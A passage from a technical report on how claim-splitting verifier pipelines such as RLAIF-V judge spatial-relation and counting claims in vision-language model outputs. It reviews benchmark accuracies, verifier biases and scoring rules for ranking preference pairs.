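"Left" can mean the viewer's left or an object's own left. Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022), in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, give the example of a potted plant beside a bench, which is on the left for someone looking at the photograph but on the right from the bench's point of view. Linguists call these the relative and intrinsic frames of reference.

Liu and colleagues built a test from captions that people marked as true or false, and counted a caption as true if it was true from either the viewer's perspective or the object's. Of 616 true captions about left and right, 84% were true only from the viewer's perspective, 11% only from the object's, and 5% from both. The object's perspective was more common when the caption mentioned a person (16%) than when it didn't (9%).

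The either-frame rule is lenient: it counts both "The plant is left of the bench" and "The plant is right of the bench" as true, so two contradictory responses can both pass. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, always use the viewer's left, which gives each claim a single answer. This convention probably suits current verifiers too, since Cui and colleagues cite research showing that models default to the camera's viewpoint when the frame is unclear.

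A viewer-based rule can still fail if the splitter rewrites a claim. Suppose a man faces the camera and a response places the dog "on the man's left", which should be the right side of the photograph. If the splitter changes this to "The dog is to the left of the man", most readers would look on the other side, and a correct statement would become a false claim. The splitter should therefore keep possessives such as "the man's left".

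Other relations are vague. "Behind the chair" can mean farther from the camera or on the side with the backrest. "Near" has no fixed distance, and a person near an oven is usually much closer to it than a person near a train is to the train. Liu and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed about "near", "close to" and "in front of" but rarely about "part of" or "inside". They judged about 30 of 100 disagreements to be mistakes and the rest to be open to more than one reading. RLAIF-V counts a vague claim as a hallucination if the verifier answers "no", even where a reasonable person would have accepted the claim.

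Most of the relation questions generated for *VLM-UQBench* (2026) had no single answer. The paper used a program to write questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, then checked them against a complete record of each scene. Of 150 relation questions, 70 referred to an object that the description didn't uniquely identify and another 24 had more than one correct answer, which left 56. The same check flagged 23 of 150 attribute questions and no counting questions. People would probably write clearer questions than the program did, but a splitter that can't see the image can easily leave the same ambiguity in its claims.

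### Relations guessed from habit

A verifier can often answer a question about a relation correctly without using the image. Mugs are usually on tables, so "yes" is a good guess for "Is the mug on the table?" To rule this out, Kamath and colleagues took their own photographs of each pair of objects in four arrangements, such as a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table. They included unusual arrangements, such as a dog on a table, since dogs in photographs are usually under one. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) later built the *Reefknot* benchmark and removed questions that a model can answer without the image, such as "Is the window on the wall?"

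Prior expectations help models more with some relations than with others. Cui and colleagues cite a study of 14 models that used blank images as a control. It found that answers about up and down relied largely on prior expectations, while capable models based their answers about left and right on the image. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6, a proprietary model, was right on 93% of questions about "in front of" but only 76% about "left of" and 83% about "right of". It answered every question about "behind" and "next to" correctly, but there were only 3 and 8 of those, compared with more than 300 each for left and right.

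A verifier may miss a policy model's errors about relations if both models default to the most common arrangement of objects. If a photograph shows a mug under a table and the policy model writes that the mug is on the table, the verifier is likely to accept the claim. A benchmark in which most relations are ordinary would not reveal this problem, because the default answer is usually correct.

### How often verifiers get relations right

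Early results were poor. Liu and colleagues trained three models on their true/false captions and tested CLIP without further training. Kamath and colleagues asked models to pick the right caption from four that differed only in the preposition. *Reefknot* used yes/no questions, half of which had the answer "yes". The table gives the best result on each of the first two tests and the *Reefknot* result for MiniCPM, the best open model overall.

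| Test | Task | Chance | Model | Accuracy | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Visual Spatial Reasoning* | true or false | about 50% | LXMERT | 70.1% | 95.4% |
| *What's "up" with vision-language models?* | one of four captions | 25% | BLIP-VQA | 47.8% | 100% |
| *Reefknot*, positions | yes or no | 50% | MiniCPM | 68.1% | – |
| *Reefknot*, actions | yes or no | 50% | MiniCPM | 72.4% | – |

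CLIP scored 56.0% on the true/false captions, and all the models that Liu and colleagues trained scored close to chance on questions about which way an object was facing. On *Reefknot*, GPT-4o scored 67.4% on positions and 73.7% on actions, about the same as MiniCPM. Captions in training data often mention what people are doing but rarely where things are, which may explain why positions are harder than actions. Kamath and colleagues found common spatial prepositions in only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large training collection.

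*Reefknot* also found a yes-bias. MiniCPM wrongly answered "yes" twice as often as it wrongly answered "no". Its overall error rate on the yes/no questions was about 30%, so it accepted roughly 40% of false relations and rejected roughly 20% of true ones. If a description contained four true relation claims and one false one, a verifier with these rates would reject an average of 0.8 true claims and 0.6 false ones, so most of its rejections would be mistakes.

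Newer open models do much better on simple photographs. Song and colleagues used Kamath and colleagues' pictures but asked two-way questions, such as whether one object is to the left or right of another. They also asked each question with the two objects' roles reversed and counted how often a model answered both versions correctly. Random guessing gives 50% on single questions and 25% on pairs. A model that always answers "left" also gets 50% on single questions, but 0% on pairs.

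| Model | Single questions | Both versions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.4% | 75.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 84.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.3% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 96.3% | 94.3% |

If Qwen3-VL-8B were equally accurate on true and false claims, it would reject an average of 0.94 false claims and 0.23 true ones in the five-claim description, so four in five of its rejections would be correct. A real pipeline would probably do worse, because the photographs show two household objects with little in the background, and a bias toward answering "yes" can't affect a choice between "left" and "right". RLAIF-V uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is the man standing to the left of the bicycles?", where that bias can affect the answer.

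LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy depends heavily on the test. It scored 85.4% on these photographs, but *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (2026) reports only 50.3% for it on questions about actions in real images from MMRel, a yes/no benchmark. Guessing would score about the same if the two answers were equally common. Jing and Du used a LLaVA-1.5 model as their verifier, so extracting relations carefully may have helped less than it should have.

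Accuracy on yes/no questions can also make a model look better than it is. *When Relations Break* (2026) tested open models on R-Bench, another yes/no benchmark for relations. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 78.0% and Llama-3.2-11B scored 81.2%, well above 50%. But DeepSeek-Janus scored exactly 64.66% whether the images were upright or turned on either side, which suggests that it gave every question the same answer. If so, about 65% of the questions have the same correct answer, and a model can score that much without using the images.

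Larger open models are good at comparing distances but less good at judging directions. In *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered 87.8% of multiple-choice questions about relative distance and over 70% of those about direction. Its accuracy fell to 47.7% when the questions asked for a distance as a number. A verifier may therefore be fairly reliable on "The lamp is closer than the door" but not on "The lamp is two metres from the door".

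### Ways to make the check stronger

The pipeline can also ask each question in both directions. If a verifier answers "yes" to both "Is the man to the left of the bicycles?" and "Are the bicycles to the left of the man?", at least one answer is wrong, and the pipeline can treat the verdict as unreliable. This would catch the repeated answers that Cui and colleagues describe. It doubles the number of questions and doesn't work for relations such as "next to", which are true in both directions.

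The verifier's probabilities may also help identify false claims. In *Reefknot*, LLaVA gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.67, compared with a usual level of nearly 0.9. RLAIF-V's rule would accept a wrong "yes" at 0.67. If the remaining 0.33 went to "no", CapMAS with its threshold π at 1.0 would reject the claim, because the gap between "yes" and "no" would be 0.34 and CapMAS requires at least 0.37. But a stricter threshold also rejects true relations for which the gap is small, and *Reefknot* doesn't measure that trade-off for claim checking.

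A pipeline could also measure positions instead of asking about them. Suppose an object detector finds the centre of the man 720 pixels from the left edge of the photograph and the centre of the bicycles 350 pixels from it. The man is then to the right of the bicycles, and a program can reject the claim without a vision-language model. This works for left, right, above and below as the viewer sees them. It doesn't work for "behind", "facing" or "chasing", and Liu and colleagues argue that rules can't settle most spatial relations.

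The verifier could receive the measurements as extra text. *When More Is Less* (2026) gave models explicit spatial information about each image and raised accuracy by up to 9.6% on two benchmarks, one of them Liu and colleagues' captions. Telling the models to reason about space was less dependable, raising accuracy by up to 12.2% on the other benchmark but lowering it by up to 2.0% on the captions.

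### Planted errors in captions

Lee and colleagues tested whether a score based on splitting detects relation errors at all. They took detailed human-written captions for photographs in the DOCCI dataset and had GPT-4o make three altered versions of each. One version mentions an object that isn't there, another changes some attributes, and the third changes spatial relations, for example from a feather flying above a cat to one flying below it.

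To score a caption, GPT-4o split it into atomic claims and judged each one using the photograph and a reference caption by another person. The score is the percentage of claims judged true. Lee and colleagues compared it with eight other measures, three of which are in the table. CLAIR uses GPT-4o to grade the whole caption against the reference, ALOHa looks for objects that the reference doesn't support, and CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well the caption matches the image.

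| Caption | Claims judged true | CLAIR | ALOHa | CLIPScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62.8 | 86.9 | 36.2 | 81.3 |
| Extra object | 52.3 | 85.2 | 31.5 | 81.0 |
| Changed attributes | 60.9 | 80.0 | 34.3 | 80.9 |
| Changed relations | 51.9 | 83.5 | 36.9 | 81.4 |

Changing the relations lowered the claim-based score by 10.9 points, while CLIPScore and ALOHa rose slightly. CLIP treats a text largely as an unordered collection of words and processes at most 77 tokens, so replacing "above" with "below" has little effect on its score. ALOHa checks only objects, which stayed the same. The claim-based result shows that splitting text into claims can preserve relations and that a strong verifier can then catch many of the false ones.

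But GPT-4o was given a reference caption, which RLAIF-V's verifier doesn't get. If the caption places the feather above the cat, GPT-4o can reject "The feather is below the cat" by comparing the two sentences, without checking the position in the photograph. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat this test with the image alone. Even with the reference, GPT-4o judged more than a third of the claims in the original captions to be false, although people had written those captions carefully. Lee and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's limited understanding of images.

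The results also don't establish that relation errors are easier to detect than attribute errors, because the relation captions may simply contain more errors. The prompt for attribute errors asked GPT-4o to change about three words, while the prompt for relation errors set no number.

### Relation questions after RLAIF-V training

If verifiers judge relations badly, training on their verdicts might improve a model's claims about relations less than its other claims. The most direct evidence comes from RefoMB, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with GPT-4V's. Yu and colleagues report how often each model won on trustworthiness, which depends on the number of hallucinations. In the test set, 38 of the 261 questions are about relations, and in the development set, 14 of 99 are.

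| Model | Questions | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | relations, test | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | all, test | 36.8% | 44.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | relations, development | 33.3% | 42.0% |
| OmniLMM (12B) | relations, test | 35.5% | 56.6% |
| OmniLMM (12B) | all, test | 45.4% | 54.8% |
| OmniLMM (12B) | relations, development | 33.3% | 57.1% |

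On the test set, LLaVA-1.5 gained less on relations than on questions overall, while OmniLMM gained more than twice as much on relations as it did overall. With 38 relation questions, LLaVA-1.5's gain amounts to one extra win and OmniLMM's to eight. The choice of verifier doesn't obviously explain the difference, since LLaVA-1.5 learned from the verdicts of LLaVA-NeXT, the stronger verifier in Yu and colleagues' comparison, while OmniLMM learned from its own verdicts.

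Another result shows how unstable scores from such small samples are. When Yu and colleagues had the trained LLaVA-1.5 write several responses and keep the best one, it won 63.4% of the time on relation questions in the development set but only 38.2% in the test set.

The category is also broader than positions, covering spatial relations, relationships between people and other connections between parts of an image. A model could improve at inferring that two people are friends without getting better at telling left from right. The RefoMB figures are therefore compatible with a large benefit for relations, a small one, or no benefit specific to relations.

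## Counting claims

Response A in the bicycle example also mentions two bicycles when there are three, and the invented verifier accepted that claim. A counting error can go undetected if the splitter drops a number that the response only implies, or if the verifier approves a number that is off by one.

### Numbers that disappear in the split

Suppose a photograph shows two men in a kitchen. One is reading a book while he stirs a pot, and the other is asleep in a chair. A response reads, "One man is reading, another is sleeping and a third is cooking." A splitter could return "A man is reading", "A man is sleeping" and "A man is cooking". All three claims are true, even though the response describes three men instead of two.

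If x, y and z stand for men in the photograph, the response states

∃x ∃y ∃z (Reads(x) ∧ Sleeps(y) ∧ Cooks(z) ∧ x ≠ y ∧ x ≠ z ∧ y ≠ z).

The claims keep the three activities but lose the three inequalities, which require the men to be different people. Leaving "another" and "a third" in the claims helps only a little, because a verifier given "Is a third man cooking?" might check for three men or just for a man who is cooking.

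An explicit total such as "There are three men" avoids this problem because it stays a single claim, which a verifier can reject if it detects only two men. A splitter could preserve implied totals by adding a claim such as "There are at least three men" when a sentence lists different people. This claim follows from the response, and it needs "at least" because the response doesn't rule out a fourth man. RLAIF-V's prompt has no such rule, so its splitter may well omit the total.

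Vague quantities can disappear too. In an example from Jing and colleagues, an answer mentions several cars parked along a road, and the resulting facts are "There are cars" and "The cars are parked". An answer that called two cars "several" would also pass. Keeping the word makes verification harder, because people would disagree about whether three cars are "several". A sensible rule would reject a vague quantity only when no ordinary reading fits, such as "several" for a single car. For "about forty birds", the pipeline could accept any count within, say, 10% of forty.

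### Exactly two or at least two

"Are there two bicycles?" is ambiguous when the image shows three. The answer is "no" if "two" means exactly two, and "yes" if it means at least two. Both readings are normal English. Someone who needs seats for two guests and asks "Are there two chairs?" would expect a "yes" if the room had three. In a description, a number usually means the exact count, but the verifier receives the question without the description.

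| Question | Answer with three bicycles | Answer with one bicycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are there two bicycles? | yes or no | no |
| Are there at least two bicycles? | yes | no |
| Are there exactly two bicycles? | no | no |

Under the at-least reading, a claim passes if its number is too low but fails if its number is too high. This matters because models tend to undercount crowded scenes, as *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) found with a benchmark of 2,480 counting questions.

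Adding "exactly" removes the ambiguity. In RLAIF-V, the splitter would have to add the word, because the prompt that turns claims into questions forbids extra content. But "exactly" also makes a careless split more harmful. Suppose a response correctly says that two bicycles lean against a wall and a third lies on the ground. If the splitter drops the location, "There are two bicycles" still passes if "two" is read as "at least two", but "There are exactly two bicycles" is false. The splitter would need to keep the location, as in "Exactly two bicycles are leaning against the wall."

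### What counts as one bicycle

People can also disagree about the correct count. If only a wheel of a third bicycle shows from behind a pillar, both "two" and "three" are reasonable answers. People may also differ on whether to count a child's tricycle, a reflection in a window or a frame without wheels. A verifier may therefore reject a count because it applies a different convention, not because the response is wrong.

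Benchmark builders can avoid these cases. Deng and colleagues removed questions where the visual evidence was ambiguous, such as when it was unclear whether to count a heavily hidden object. For dense scenes, they scattered symbols on a blank canvas because many photographs of real crowds were too ambiguous to verify. A training pipeline has to handle whatever the policy model writes about any photograph it receives, so benchmark accuracy probably overstates how accurate the verifier will be in training. The prompt could at least set a convention, such as counting partly hidden objects if they are recognisable and ignoring reflections.

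### Why a yes/no question is a weak test

A verifier that can't distinguish two bicycles from three may accept whichever number a yes/no question states. A count that is off by one is also plausible, since a street with three bicycles looks much like a street with two. The rest of the scene doesn't conflict with the wrong count, as it might with a claim that the street contains an elephant.

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how a false number in the prompt affects three open models with about 7 billion parameters. It used only images for which a model had already answered "How many?" correctly. The new prompt told the model to describe too many objects, such as four waterlilies when there were three. The models followed the false number in roughly 20–40% of cases when the image had two to four objects, and the rate approached 80–90% above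 four. The models were also less confident in their correct counts above four, which may be why the prompt had more influence there. The rates may be lower for yes/no questions, because an instruction to describe four flowers is more leading than a question about whether there are four.

Yes/no counting questions are difficult even without a misleading prompt. *GroundCount* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with up to 4 billion parameters on PhD, a yes/no benchmark. Accuracy was 64.0–74.7% on counting, compared with 70.3–89.6% on whether an object was present. When a false description accompanied the image, counting accuracy fell to 33–53%. A wrong number in a response could similarly lower the accuracy of a verifier that sees the whole response.

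Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2024), in *Quantity Matters*, came closer to measuring how often a model accepts a wrong count. They gave four open models statements such as "There are 3 dogs in this picture, is that correct?" Every number was right in one run, while in another, half were right and the rest came from a range around the right one. A model that accepts a share t of true counts and a share x of nearby false ones should answer "yes" to (t + x)/2 of the statements in the mixed run. LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted 74.9% of true counts and answered "yes" 60.4% of the time in the mixed run, so x is about 46%. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to the other models.

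| Model | True counts accepted | "Yes" in the mixed run | Nearby false counts accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.9% | 60.4% | about 46% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.5% | 65.6% | about 56% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 75.1% | 63.9% | about 53% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.2% | 98.4% | about 98% |

These models date from 2023. Some of the wrong acceptances may come from reading a number as "at least" that number. Some of the false numbers were off by more than one, which probably made them easier to reject than numbers off by only one.

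Zhang and colleagues also asked each model to confirm its own count. LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to 84.3% of its own counts, but only 43.7% of all its verdicts, "yes" or "no", were correct. It therefore gave a wrong count and then confirmed it in at least 41% of cases. Self-checking may do little to catch wrong counts, at least with a model this weak.

No published study seems to test a current open verifier separately on true counts and counts that are off by one. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) comes close. It uses grids of dice and tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern, and asks how many circles that cell contains and whether it contains the number the pattern suggests. But the suggested number is always wrong, so the yes/no question can't measure how often a model accepts a true count. *CounterCount* (2026), a benchmark of objects with unusual numbers of parts, omits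 yes/no questions because models are biased toward answering yes.

A hypothetical example shows why both rates matter. Suppose that 70 of 100 count claims are right and 30 are off by one, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the right claims and 60% of the wrong ones.

| Claims | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Off by one | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| All | 81 | 19 | 100 |

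Of the 81 accepted claims, 18 (22%) are false, compared with 30% of all claims, so an accepted claim is only slightly more likely to be true than an unchecked one. RLAIF-V scores responses by their rejected claims, but 7 of the 19 claims rejected here are true. With LLaVA-1.5-7B's rates from the earlier table, slightly more than half of the rejected claims would be true.

### Asking "How many?"

The pipeline can avoid suggesting an answer by taking the number out of the question:

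1. Store the number from the claim. For "There are two bicycles", that is 2.
2. Ask the verifier, "How many bicycles are there?"
3. Compare its answer with the stored number, and reject the claim if they differ.

This removes the at-least reading and shows how large an error is. Zhang and colleagues point out that mistaking four cats for three is much less serious than mistaking them for ten, but a yes/no verdict treats both the same. The pipeline could also keep a graded score by recording the probability the verifier assigns to "two".

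The method depends on the verifier's ability to count. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Give the Model a Finger*, using photographs with two to ten objects. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for two open models and one proprietary model, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Objects in the photograph | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
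| 2 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 4 | 75 | 85 | 85 |
| 6 | 60 | 65 | 85 |
| 8 | 45 | 65 | 100 |
| 10 | 35 | 30 | 85 |

Each number had only 20 photographs, so one photograph changes a result by five percentage points. Still, the decline for the open models is clear. Most of their mistakes were small, and the answers were off by an average of about half an object over all the photographs.

Small counting mistakes make matching unreliable. With two objects, Qwen3-VL-8B would accept 95% of true counts and at most 5% of claims that there are three. With ten, it would accept only 35% of true counts. If half of its wrong answers were "nine", it would accept a false claim of nine about 33% of the time, nearly as often as the true count, so a match would be almost no evidence that the claim is right.

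Larger groups are harder still. On another set of photographs, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the exact count 60% of the time with 8 to 15 objects and 2.5% of the time with 61 to 80. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) found a similar pattern in computer-drawn images, where most open models made small errors below ten objects and much larger ones above thirty. Striped and checkered textures also made counting worse.

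Deng and colleagues' benchmark shows how much counting accuracy depends on the kind of question. Its basic questions use ordinary photographs with up to 20 objects. The table gives exact accuracy in percent.

| Questions about | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.5-122B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary objects | 78.0 | 84.1 | 90.7 |
| Objects of a given colour | 65.8 | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| Objects among look-alikes, such as real and plastic fruit | 64.0 | 71.0 | 78.0 |
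| Heavily overlapping objects | 43.7 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| Very small objects | 32.7 | 33.7 | 58.4 |
| Things that contradict expectations, such as a three-legged cat | 37.4 | 42.3 | 47.9 |

The best open model on ordinary objects, Qwen3.5-397B, reached 92.9%. A recent open verifier can therefore be useful for claims such as "There are three cups", but it is much less useful for "There are three cups behind the plates". The last row matters because the policy model and the verifier may both default to what is usual, as with relations.

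Models also make more counting errors when a scene contains several kinds of object. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), GLM-4.5V, an open model, counted simple shapes correctly 56% of the time when the image contained one kind and 43% when it contained three. With three kinds, the model also had to give three numbers in one answer, which may account for some of the difference. A pipeline can avoid that difficulty by asking about one kind of object at a time.

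Asking "How many?" introduces its own bias by suggesting that there is something to count. When Deng and colleagues asked about objects that weren't there, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered zero 96.4% of the time, but the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 55.2% of the time. With verifiers like Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would be safer to ask whether there are any bicycles before asking how many.

### Helping the verifier count

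RLAIF-V takes its verdict from the probabilities of the verifier's first word, so the verifier can't count step by step before answering, which may make it less accurate. When Deng and colleagues let Qwen3.5 models reason before answering, accuracy across the benchmark rose by 10.6 to 15.4 percentage points.

Another option is to have the verifier list the coordinates of each object along with the total. In tests by Jia and colleagues, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 69.4% to 82.2% on photographs with two to ten objects, and from 30% to 80% on those with exactly ten. Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 58.3% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, which sometimes listed far too many points. The method therefore needs testing on the particular verifier before it is used in a pipeline.

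An object detector can supply the count instead. Chen and colleagues added a detector's list of objects and their rough positions to the prompt, which raised yes/no counting accuracy by 6.2 to 7.5 points for four of their five models but lowered it for the fifth. Detectors also make mistakes. In the paper's illustration of skateboarders, the list omits two skateboards because the detector's confidence scores for them were too low.

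For large groups, the pipeline could accept approximate counts, but counts from current open models often fall outside even a generous margin. On Deng and colleagues' dense images, Qwen3-VL-32B was exactly right 3% of the time and within 10% of the true number 32% of the time. It may be better to leave claims about large groups out of the response score and check only numbers in the range where the verifier has proved reliable. For the two Qwen3-VL models, that range ends at around four or five objects.

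## From claim verdicts to ranked responses

Once the verifier has answered every question, the pipeline has to turn the verdicts into a ranking. Yu and colleagues use only the number of rejected claims in each response, n_rej:

S = −n_rej

Accepted claims add nothing, so a response with twenty accepted claims scores the same as one with two.

### From scores to pairs

RLAIF-V builds its preference pairs in four steps:

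1. **Sample.** The policy model writes several responses to the same image and prompt with the same decoding settings, which control how randomly it picks words. This keeps differences in style small.
2. **Compare.** The pipeline keeps every pair of responses with unequal scores and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. It drops ties, because the scores give no reason to prefer either response.
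3. **Limit.** It picks at most two pairs per prompt at random. This saves training time, and Yu and colleagues report only a minor loss in performance. It also prevents a few prompts with many unequal responses from dominating the data.
4. **Match lengths.** It drops pairs in which the preferred response is too short, until preferred and other responses differ in average length by less than one word. Otherwise the model might simply learn to write less.

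Suppose five responses to one prompt have 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4 rejected claims. They form ten pairs, one of which is a tie, and the pipeline picks two of the other nine. In four of those nine, the responses differ by only one rejection. DPO uses only the order of the two responses, not the size of the gap, so a pair with 1 and 2 rejections counts as much as a pair with 0 and 4.

Another method, *IRIS* (2026), builds preference pairs from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, which in this example have 0 and 4 rejections. Larger gaps are usually more reliable, but picking the extremes also favours responses whose scores are extreme because of scoring mistakes.

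### Testing same-model sampling

Yu and colleagues tested the first step using prompts from RLHF-V, an earlier dataset in which people corrected hallucinations in models' responses. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on three kinds of pairs. The table shows two measures from Object HalBench, the share of the model's descriptions with an invented object and the share of mentioned objects that were invented. It also shows accuracy on AMBER, another hallucination benchmark.

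| Preferred response | Other response | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented objects | AMBER accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 sample | LLaVA-1.5 sample | 10.1% | 4.7% | 80.1% |
| Human-written correction | LLaVA-1.5 sample | 25.7% | 11.8% | 73.3% |
| Human-written correction | The response that was corrected | 28.5% | 12.3% | 76.4% |

The human-written responses were of higher quality, but training on them was much less effective. Yu and colleagues suggest that these responses introduced superficial patterns. If a person wrote one response in each pair and a model wrote the other, training can favour the person's phrasing without making the model more accurate.

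Similar style doesn't seem to be enough, though. A corrected response probably keeps much of the original wording, yet the pairs in the last row gave the worst results on Object HalBench. Yu and colleagues point out that none of the responses in RLHF-V came from LLaVA-1.5. About two thirds came from Muffin and LLaVA 1.0, which tend to hallucinate on different kinds of question than LLaVA-1.5 does. Across eight categories of question, their hallucination scores had almost no correlation with LLaVA-1.5's.

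OmniLMM's hallucination scores correlated at 0.81 with LLaVA-1.5's, and pairs sampled from OmniLMM reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5. So the two responses in a pair may not need to come from the model being trained, as long as they come from one that makes similar mistakes. Eight categories are too few to settle this, and replacing a sampled response with a human-written one changes accuracy and length as well as style.

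### What matching lengths achieves

The length filter corrects the score's bias toward shorter responses, which have fewer claims for the verifier to reject. The first version of the paper by Yu and colleagues describes the same score and limit of two pairs but doesn't mention the filter.

*VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada et al., 2025) compares the lengths of the two responses in each RLAIF-V pair. The preferred response was longer in 45% of pairs, by an average of 17 tokens, and the other response was longer in 55%, by an average of 14. Preferred and rejected responses therefore had almost the same average length overall (0.45 × 17 and 0.55 × 14 are both about 7.7), although the two responses in a pair differed by 15 tokens on average.

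If the average length difference between preferred and rejected responses is near zero, the model gains little from writing shorter responses in general. It could still learn a different length bias for each kind of prompt. For example, if preferred responses were ten words shorter for descriptions and ten words longer for brief questions, the overall average could be zero.

Wadhawan and colleagues avoid most of this by having GPT-4o edit a correct response to add an error, so the two responses differ by only 3 tokens on average. They argue that DPO can exploit the larger differences in other datasets, including RLAIF-V. Their main evidence comes from POVID, which has an average length difference similar to RLAIF-V's. The model very quickly learned to tell POVID's preferred responses from the others, which suggests it was relying on superficial differences. However, their comparison of training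 curves doesn't include RLAIF-V.

The filter may also remove useful pairs. Suppose two descriptions are identical except that one has an extra sentence about a fence that isn't there. The better description is shorter because it leaves out the hallucination, but the filter may drop the pair if the difference in length is large enough.

### Counting or taking a proportion

The obvious alternative to counting is to divide the number of rejected claims by the total number of claims, m. A lower proportion n_rej/m is better. The two methods can disagree when responses differ in length:

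| Response | Claims | Rejected | Score by counting | Proportion rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 20 | 3 | −3 | 15% |
| Short | 4 | 1 | −1 | 25% |

The short response ranks higher by number of errors, but the long one has the lower proportion of errors. A reader who will rely on every statement may prefer the short response because it has one error rather than three, while a reader who wants to know how far to trust any single statement may prefer the long one.

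The proportion is easy to lower without fixing any errors. Adding three trivial truths, such as "The picture is in colour", to the short response would give it one rejection among seven claims, or 14.3%, which is lower than the long response's proportion. The splitter can also lower the proportion, with no change to the response, by listing true claims twice or dividing them more finely.

Counting errors avoids this problem but penalises longer responses. If a model gets 5% of its claims wrong regardless of length, a 20-claim response contains one error on average and a 4-claim response contains 0.2. The shorter response will usually score at least as well, even though the model's error rate is the same for both.

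Yu and colleagues trained models with each method. In their supplement, they call the proportion REJ-P. They call the count REJ-N in the text and REJ-C in the results table.

| Measure | Counting | Proportion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agreement with the pairs | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object | 13.3% | 27.1% |
| Object HalBench, invented objects | 7.5% | 13.9% |
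| Human evaluation, responses with a hallucination | 41.8% | 53.4% |
| AMBER accuracy | 79.9% | 78.1% |

Counting did better on every measure. The figures for whole responses may favour it, because a shorter response has fewer chances to contain an error. But counting also did much better on the share of invented objects, which, as a proportion, doesn't favour shorter responses in the same way.

The agreement figures are less certain than they look. A pair counts as agreement if people judge the preferred response at least as good as the other, so ties count in the method's favour. Yu and colleagues don't say how many pairs people judged. The percentages would fit a sample of only 30 pairs, with agreement on 29 in one case and 25 in the other.

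They also don't explain why counting works better. One possible reason is how the two methods handle near-ties. Suppose two responses each have one rejected claim, but one has ten claims in total and the other has eleven. Counting gives them equal scores, so the pair is dropped. The proportion ranks the longer response higher because 9.1% of its claims are rejected instead of 10%, although the extra claim may be trivial or an accident of how the response was split into claims. Using the proportion could therefore add many pairs whose order has little to do with accuracy, and some of them would teach the model to pad its responses.

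### How verifier errors affect the ranking

A verifier's mistakes can change which response wins. Suppose it rejects 60% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If a fifth of all claims are false, its overall accuracy is 84%, close to the 85% that Jing and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5. The expected number of rejections for a response is then

0.6 × (false claims) + 0.1 × (true claims)

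The table applies this to three invented pairs. In each, the better response has fewer false claims. The probabilities assume that the verifier's mistakes are independent.

| Better response | Worse response | Expected rejections | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 true, 1 false | 7 true, 3 false | 1.5 and 2.5 | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| 9 true, 1 false | 8 true, 2 false | 1.5 and 2.0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
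| 19 true, 1 false | 4 true, 2 false | 2.5 and 1.6 | 20% | 22% | 58% |

RLAIF-V drops ties, so wrongly ordered pairs make up a larger share of the pairs it keeps. For responses like those in the second row, about a third of the remaining pairs would be in the wrong order.

In the last row, the better response usually loses because its 19 true claims lead to almost two mistaken rejections on average, even though it has only one false claim. At these rates, six true claims add as many rejections on average as one false claim, so the better response gets more rejections on average whenever it has more than six extra true claims for each false claim it avoids. The proportion of rejected claims would usually rank this pair correctly, since its expected value is 12.5% for the better response and 27% for the other.

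If the error rates are known, the pipeline can correct for mistaken rejections. Let a be the share of false claims that the verifier rejects and b the share of true ones. The estimated number of false claims is

(n_rej − b × m) / (a − b)

For the expected rejections in the last row, the correction gives 1 and 2, the true numbers. It requires claims that people have already labelled, and the error rates differ between types of claim, such as those about objects and those about relations. A response can also gain from padding with trivial truths, because a verifier probably rejects them less often than other true claims.

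Ranking responses from the same model is easier than the table suggests, because two descriptions of one image often share many claims. If the verifier gives a shared claim the same verdict both times, that verdict affects both scores equally. Suppose the responses in the first row share seven true claims and one false one. Then only the remaining claims can affect the order, two true ones in the better response and two false ones in the worse, and the chance of ranking the responses wrongly falls from 16% to about 4%. But if the responses word a shared claim differently, the verifier may give different verdicts, and its errors then no longer cancel.

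Another option is to keep only pairs whose scores differ by at least two. If the responses in the first row shared no claims, this would keep 43% of such pairs instead of 79%, and the share in the wrong order would fall from 20% to 12%.

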